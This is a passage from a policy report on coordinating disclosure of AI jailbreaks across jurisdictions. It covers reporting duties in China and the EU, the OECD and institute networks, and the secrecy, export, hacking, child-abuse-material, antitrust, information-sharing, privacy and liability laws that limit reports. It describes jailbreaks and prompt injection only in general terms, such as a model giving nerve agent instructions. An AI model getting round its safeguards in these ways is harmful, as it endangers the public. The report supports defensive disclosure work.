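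Whichever order she chose, the American company might also be unable to insist on the full 60 days. Under the code, a signatory's disclosure procedure for outside evaluators may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The 30 business days would end around 20 January, though the researcher could still agree to wait until February.

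### What early reporting to China has done

China's two-day rule has applied to software for five years, but the most serious accusation against it is difficult to prove. Critics believe that Chinese intelligence services use the reported flaws to attack foreign systems before anyone has fixed them. Microsoft suggested in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the rule, in its first full year, was probably why Chinese state groups were using more previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how reports sent to the industry ministry could reach organisations connected to China's Ministry of State Security.

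The Chinese government denies such hacking and says the rule is meant to get vulnerabilities fixed quickly. Microsoft's observation is consistent with the accusation but does not establish it, because state hackers could have found more vulnerabilities themselves, or defenders could have become better at noticing attacks. Stronger evidence would be several cases in which a company reported a vulnerability to the ministry and a state group began exploiting it days later. Outsiders can rarely find such cases because the reports are secret. Cary and Del Rosso's work shows that state hackers have the opportunity to exploit reported vulnerabilities, which is reason enough for anyone who finds a dangerous attack to be careful with it.

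The Log4Shell case is clearer evidence that the ministry expects early reports. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the vulnerability to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected program. The following month Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended the company for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information, because it had not told the ministry promptly. Alibaba had not made the program, so the two-day duty did not obviously apply to it. A Chinese AI company that received the Berlin researcher's report would probably remember this case, and might tell the ministry even if its lawyers doubted that a jailbreak was a vulnerability.

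### The dispute over the EU's 24 hours

Many security specialists feared that the EU would create a similar danger. In October 2023, while the Cyber Resilience Act was still a draft, about fifty of them signed an open letter against its 24-hour notice requirement. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to information on unfixed vulnerabilities, which spies could steal or governments could use for surveillance. They also thought officials might interfere with researchers and companies still preparing a fix. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, on the commentary site cyberresilienceact.eu, describes the reports collected under the finished law as both a powerful defensive tool and an extraordinary target.

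Defenders of the duty can point out that it applies only after malicious use begins, when at least one attacker already knows the weakness and the authorities may be able to warn other victims. Under China's rule, by contrast, the government can be the first outsider to learn of a vulnerability. The EU's first notice can also be very short. It must name the EU countries where the company knows the product is available, but need not explain how to carry out the attack. The 72-hour notice gives only the general nature of the exploit.

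The final text contains further protections. If spreading the details would create an imminent high risk, ENISA can at first receive only a general description. Where no fix exists, the authorities must share information only with those who need it. Reporting alone does not increase a company's liability.

These protections answer much of the criticism, but they depend on officials using them well. In most cases the first CSIRT and ENISA still receive the notice at once, so a delay mainly limits how many other countries receive it. ENISA must report on trends every two years, with the first report due by September 2028. The notification duty has applied for less than three months, which is too short to judge whether it has led to faster warnings or to leaks.

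The United States has a less secretive alternative. CISA publishes a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, a category that *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares with the EU's "actively exploited" one. CISA adds an entry only when there is clear advice on what to do about the vulnerability, so the catalogue helps defenders without collecting secret reports of unfixed flaws. But each entry also needs a CVE identifier, which would exclude most jailbreaks.

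### The OECD and the network of AI institutes

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has done the most to standardise incident reports. Its AI Incidents Monitor gathers cases from the news. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 items, such as what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. Seven of the items are mandatory. If the EU, California and South Korea all used these items, a company could send the same report to all three, and researchers could compare reports.

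The European Commission (2025) said in draft guidance on the AI Act that it would try to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible. According to Freshfields, however, the draft covers only the duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed. It does not cover the reporting duty for advanced models, which is already in force and is the most relevant to jailbreaks. For now, the OECD's framework has little influence on what OpenAI or Mistral must report to the EU.

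The framework is also designed for describing events after they happen. It offers no confidential channel for reporting a working attack, and the OECD would not tell three developers about a jailbreak or arrange a date for publishing it. A common form could still help with embargoes if governments added fields for whether the attack still works, which other companies and authorities know about it, and when the parties plan to publish. An official in Dublin would then see that the report from the American company was part of a wider disclosure.

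Government testing institutes have their own network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members run joint tests to learn why two institutes get different results from the same model. One reason can be that they test in different languages or with different settings. These tests could help members agree on whether a reported jailbreak works.

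The network does not coordinate disclosure of live attacks. It has no public address where the Berlin researcher could send her finding, and no published rules on who would receive it or how long members would keep it secret. Individual institutes handle working jailbreaks, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but pass them to the developer under separate arrangements.

Britain and the United States are the members best placed to go further, because AISI and CAISI already test some of the same models. They could agree that when one finds a transferable jailbreak, it will tell the other and every affected developer on the same day. China is not a member, so its developers would need separate notice, and the two-day rule would still apply to whatever they received.

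## How secrecy, export and liability laws limit who may be told

Some laws require companies to report an attack, while others forbid people to pass on part of the evidence. The strictest limits cover nuclear weapon designs and sexual images of children, where good intentions offer little protection. Researchers and companies also worry about hacking law, competition law and lawsuits. These laws probably allow most jailbreak reports, but legal uncertainty can still keep a finder or developer silent.

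### Classified information

A jailbreak report usually includes some of the model's answers to show that the jailbreak works. If the answers explain how to design a nuclear weapon, the report may be secret under US law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it. Only people with a security clearance may receive it. Passing it on is a crime if whoever shares it has reason to believe that doing so will harm the United States or help a foreign country.

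It is uncertain whether this rule can bind a private person who never had access to government secrets. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had based on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the question. A model that pieced together a weapon design from public papers would raise the same question.

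The classification rules for chemical and biological weapons are narrower. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the US government owns, produces or controls. A pathogen recipe that a researcher gets from a chatbot at home does not qualify. But if testers at CAISI got the same recipe, or a government scientist confirmed that the researcher's copy would work, officials could classify the result. They would have good reason to, because knowing which recipe works would greatly help someone who has ten plausible ones.

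The developer's staff may then be unable to see the evidence against their own model. Foreign developers are worse off, because the United States shares Restricted Data only with countries that have a special agreement, such as the one it signed with Britain in 1958. Cleared British officials might learn of a nuclear jailbreak that worked on a French or Chinese model before anyone at Mistral or DeepSeek did.

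Secrecy about nuclear weapon designs is easy to defend because the designs stay dangerous for decades and nobody can patch them. This secrecy need not stop a developer from blocking a jailbreak, since the developer needs to know the method and the subject but not whether every detail of the answer was correct. In 2025, Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's technical staff. Officials could describe a jailbreak to other developers in the same way.

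### Export controls

US export controls cover information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that national's country. Permanent residents are exempt. Without the rule, a foreign government could obtain technology it isn't allowed to buy by sending someone to work at an American company.

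The June 2026 order against Anthropic also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Its legal basis was disputed. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded an explanation and that a legal technology firm, Legion LegalTech, sued. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reconsider.

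That order restricted the use of two models and, as far as is publicly known, did not forbid anyone from discussing a jailbreak of them. It could still have obstructed disclosure, because a researcher barred from using a model cannot reproduce an attack on it or check the fix. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If a coordinator had to check the nationality of the people who report attacks, it could not accept anonymous reports, which CERT/CC currently does.

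A description of how a jailbreak works is probably not controlled technology in most cases. The model's answer may be controlled if it contains production steps for a listed pathogen or code for breaking into computers. However, in 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls, exempted "vulnerability disclosure" from its controls on technology for intrusion software. The exemption, which the United States has adopted, covers reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them.

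The exemption should therefore protect a researcher who sends OpenAI or CERT/CC a jailbreak that produces exploit code, if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. It would not cover a report to a journalist, or one containing instructions for growing a pathogen.

US export rules also exclude published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. But researchers can lose the research exclusion if they agree to limit publication for commercial or national security reasons. Someone who signs the NDA for a biological bounty might therefore have less protection under export law than someone who always intended to publish.

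A licence is a poor substitute for these exceptions. The Commerce Department's *Guidelines for Preparing BIS Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (Last, 2024) mainly addresses deemed-export applications for employees, although it also covers foreign students in research. Unlike employers, who know months ahead whom they want to hire, a developer does not know who will find the next jailbreak. US agencies can take up to 90 days to decide on an application, which is longer than many disclosure embargoes. A US licence also offers no protection abroad, since the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, state that complying with them does not remove obligations under foreign law.

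China published draft controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. So a researcher in Berlin could still test a Chinese chatbot. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

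A jailbreak method is not obviously one of the 23 technologies, but a Chinese developer might need permission to send a foreign company the model or training method behind a new safeguard. China's commerce ministry says one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse. Sharing safeguards also helps prevent misuse, so an exception for it would be easy to justify.

Export law in both countries exempts public information, so a researcher who posts a technique online may face less legal risk than one who sends it privately to a foreign developer, even though the private message is much less dangerous. The vulnerability-disclosure exemption corrects this imbalance for hacking. Governments could extend it to private reports about any AI safeguard, provided the recipient can fix the problem or coordinate a response and the reporter leaves out the most dangerous details.

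### Hacking law and safe harbours for researchers

A researcher who tests a model for dangerous answers usually breaks the developer's terms of use and can lose their account. It is less clear whether the researcher also commits a crime. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not exceed their access merely by using it for an improper purpose. A paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot on their own account therefore has a good argument that they committed no crime, but that argument does not cover a customer who uses prompt injection to read somebody else's email.

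In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It also describes research into security flaws, and showing that a chatbot gives advice on poisons may not count as finding one.

Another US law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but exempts good-faith security research. In 2024 researchers asked the Copyright Office for a further exemption for testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The office declined, largely because it was not convinced that copyright law was the obstacle. The decision gave researchers some reassurance about copyright law but no protection against companies suspending their accounts, which was their bigger problem.

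Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be riskier for testers. It prohibits knowingly gaining unauthorised access to a program or data, and Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research. If a developer's terms forbid jailbreaking, a prosecutor could argue that jailbreaking its model is unauthorised access. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities.

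EU law requires member states to make serious illegal access a crime when the intruder gets past a security measure, but leaves most protection for researchers to each country. Belgium has protected them since 2023 if they promptly report what they find to the organisation concerned and to the national cybersecurity centre, and do not publish without the centre's agreement. Portugal added a similar protection in December 2025, but only for researchers who seek no financial gain beyond their ordinary pay, which might exclude someone hoping for a bounty. Both laws were written for vulnerabilities in computer systems, so a tester whose only finding is that a model gives a harmful answer cannot be sure of being covered.

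Companies have reason to resist a general right to attack their systems. A criminal could claim to be a researcher after being caught, and heavy testing can disrupt a service or expose customers' conversations. A safe harbour can deal with these risks by setting limits in advance. It could allow people to test only their own accounts, require them to stop if they reach someone else's data, and protect them only if they report promptly.

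For now the clearest protection for jailbreak testing is the developer's written permission. Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 invites jailbreak reports, and accepted participants in the biological bounties have permission to test within the rules. In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that companies can adopt to authorise AI testing. One company's permission does not bind another, so someone who tries a Claude jailbreak on Gemini to find out whether Google needs a warning would need Google's permission too.

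### Material that is illegal to hold

If a jailbreak makes an image generator produce sexual images of children, following the usual advice to save the evidence and attach it to the report is legally risky. In the United States it is a crime to knowingly possess or distribute such images, including computer-generated ones that look like real photographs of a child. Sending one to the developer can count as distribution.

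US law provides a narrow defence to a charge of possessing child sexual abuse images. It applies to someone who had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, and let nobody else see them. A researcher who emailed an image to three developers to warn them would fall outside it. Britain allows possession for a "legitimate reason", but a court decides afterwards whether the reason was good enough.

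Legislators have kept the exceptions narrow because each copy of a real abuse image harms the victim again, and because offenders would otherwise claim to be doing research. Realistic generated images can also show identifiable children, and they make it harder for the police to find children who need rescuing. Because the exceptions are narrow, almost nobody outside the authorities can lawfully test whether a model's safeguards against such images work.

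Longpre and colleagues marked only one of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, the AI Incident Database, as giving guidance on illegal material. Google separately directs researchers to its form for reporting illegal content. During the consultation for FLARE-AI, child-safety experts warned that a reporting form could accidentally spread illegal images, so FLARE-AI diverts reports of such images before anyone can attach a file.

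A researcher can still help the developer without keeping or sending the image. The report could give the model, the account and the time of the request, so the developer could find the output in its own logs. US companies that discover such material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and they have legal protection when they do. The researcher should not repeat the attack to see whether it still works. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-safety organisations test whether models can produce such material, which is better than a general exception for researchers.

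British law can also apply to text. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and a chatbot's instructions for making a bomb could qualify. The Act accepts academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. An amateur who finds jailbreaks at home would have to persuade a court that reporting a flaw is also a reasonable excuse, so they have good reason to delete the instructions once the developer has the jailbreak method.

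### Competition law

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict competition, for example by fixing prices or dividing up customers. Companies that share jailbreaks are rivals who have to talk regularly about their products. The Frontier Model Forum's members and their lawyers took a year to settle the terms of their sharing agreement, so the law can delay sharing even when it does not forbid it.

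US antitrust enforcers have said repeatedly that companies may share technical information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that they meant details such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, not prices, costs or business plans. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, cited that statement in 2026 and offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

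The call for an antitrust exemption came mainly from a separate debate about slowing AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an intentional slowdown and asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between rivals. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, accused the largest companies of trying to shape the rules for themselves. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk.

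An agreement to hold back products is harder to defend than an agreement to share information about attacks. If three developers share a jailbreak and agree on a date to publish it, they do little to restrict competition. If they also agree that none will release a new model until all three have repaired their old ones, customers lose a choice and the slowest company benefits. Mondaq's article notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle questions about release dates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors about agreements to hold back products, not about sharing jailbreaks.

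The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), a bill from two US senators, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information in good faith about serious AI security risks. These risks include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over an AI system. The exemption would also cover agreements to delay a release, if the companies first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

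The bill would let at most an "insubstantial part" of the cooperation serve another purpose, and a company that received information would need internal controls against misusing it. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had met the bill's conditions. The bill would clearly cover a jailbreak that produced nerve agent instructions, but probably not one that produced ordinary phishing emails.

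Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered a very similar text in the House in June that also included notice to the FTC. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December. An American exemption would not protect the same companies from European competition authorities.

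Updating the 2014 statement to mention jailbreaks by name would probably be enough to cover sharing them. Companies can also use a procedure called business review to ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan. With these steps, the law would still apply to the case that worries Gomez, in which the largest companies use a safety agreement to keep smaller ones out.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

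The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is about to expire, protects American companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of cyber threats with each other or the federal government. It also exempts what they share from public records laws. The Act is often called "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA.

Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term. It lapsed in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include a ban on government pressure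 over online speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

It is unclear how many jailbreaks the Act covers. CISA (2025) advises that the Act protects AI-related information only if it meets the Act's definitions. The definition of a cyber threat indicator in the U.S. Code (2020) includes "a method of defeating a security control", which seems to describe a jailbreak. But the Act defines security controls as protections for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems and their data. The Act also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

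A prompt injection that steals a hospital's email fits these definitions well. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain a nerve agent may not, because it leaves the chatbot's own data and service unharmed. The Act's protection could therefore be weakest for the most dangerous jailbreaks. NVIDIA relies on the same distinction when it argues against CVE identifiers for models.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat information, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them, for example to include attacks that copy a model by distillation. A short renewal followed by a revision would give legislators time to add attacks on AI safeguards.

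Daniel had not seen much change in sharing during the year of uncertainty, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This suggests that a brief lapse would not stop established groups from sharing. Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, may be more exposed to a lapse. Industry associations wrote in July that the administration had described the programme as dependent on the Act, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

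### Personal data in logs

Evidence of an attack often contains personal data. A developer's log may show an attacker's account and internet address, and a prompt injection may arrive in an email that names patients. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for sharing such data and imposes further conditions on sending it to most countries outside the EU. The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest, so companies can share some personal data to stop an attack, but only as much as they need.

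The US information-sharing Act similarly requires companies to remove personal information before they share, and government inspectors have not recently found violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so there is a strong case for keeping their conversations out of a file that several companies can read.

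Data protection law can restrict what companies share, but it rarely blocks a jailbreak report. The attack usually works just as well with invented names, and the recipient does not need to know who first used it. Personal data matters more when companies want to track the same attacker across several services. They could compare coded versions of account details, or leave the identification to the police. Coding the details reduces the risk but does not always take them outside the GDPR, because a company may still be able to work out who someone is.

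### Reports as evidence in a lawsuit

A developer may also worry that a report could later be used as evidence against it. If somebody uses a jailbreak to hurt people and the victims sue, a report from three months earlier would show that the developer knew about the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They think this may be one reason why companies leave reports unanswered.

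They also point to OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI later stopped supporting the bill. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that concern about liability led it or any other company to ignore a report.

Ignoring a report is a weak legal defence. The finder has a copy, and an automated reply like the one Barton-Cooper received from xAI proves that the message arrived. A jury might well think worse of a company that never opened a warning than of one that tried to fix the problem and failed. US federal courts generally bar plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, to avoid discouraging repairs.

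A new EU directive on product liability will make it less attractive for companies to hide evidence. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to hand over relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this.

Victims need access to jailbreak reports, and the risk of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to repair their models. A law that kept every such report out of court would weaken that incentive. A better compromise might protect only the extra information a developer volunteers to competitors or a coordinator, such as its analysis of why a safeguard failed. Victims could still use the original report and the record of what the developer did about it.

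### Redacted reports, licences and standing exceptions

The rules differ in how firmly they restrict a jailbreak report, and in what would make reporting easier.

| Rule | Restriction on a jailbreak report | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy | Firm for weapon-design details | Redaction; reviewers with clearances |
| Sexual images of children | Firm for the images | A report without images; authorised testers |
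| Terms of use | Firm; the finder can lose the account | The developer's written permission |
| Export control | Firm for controlled technical details, otherwise mostly feared | Redaction; a wider exception for private flaw reports |
| Data protection | Firm for personal data, not for the method | Removal of names and account details |
| Hacking and copyright law | Mostly feared when testers use their own accounts | A legal defence that mentions AI testing |
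| Competition law | Mostly feared for technical details; real for agreed delays to products | Updated guidance; business review |
| Liability | Does not forbid reporting, but may discourage it | Limited protection for volunteered analysis |

Redaction helps with four of the eight and needs no new law. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI contained redacted evidence of the chemical weapon instructions, which was enough to show what kind of answer the model had given. A coordinator could make this standard by dividing each report in two. One part would name the affected models, describe the method and summarise the harm in general terms, and could go to every affected developer. The other would contain the dangerous answers, and only people with the necessary clearance or licence could open it. Neither part should include sexual images of children.

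The attack method can itself be sensitive, so the first part, which describes it, would still need an embargo and secure handling. A developer loses little if the model's answers are left out, because it can run the attack on its own model and see them. Outside graders would still have to see the answers, so a clearinghouse that graded biological or nuclear jailbreaks would need some specialists of its own with security clearances, and a government willing to grant those clearances.
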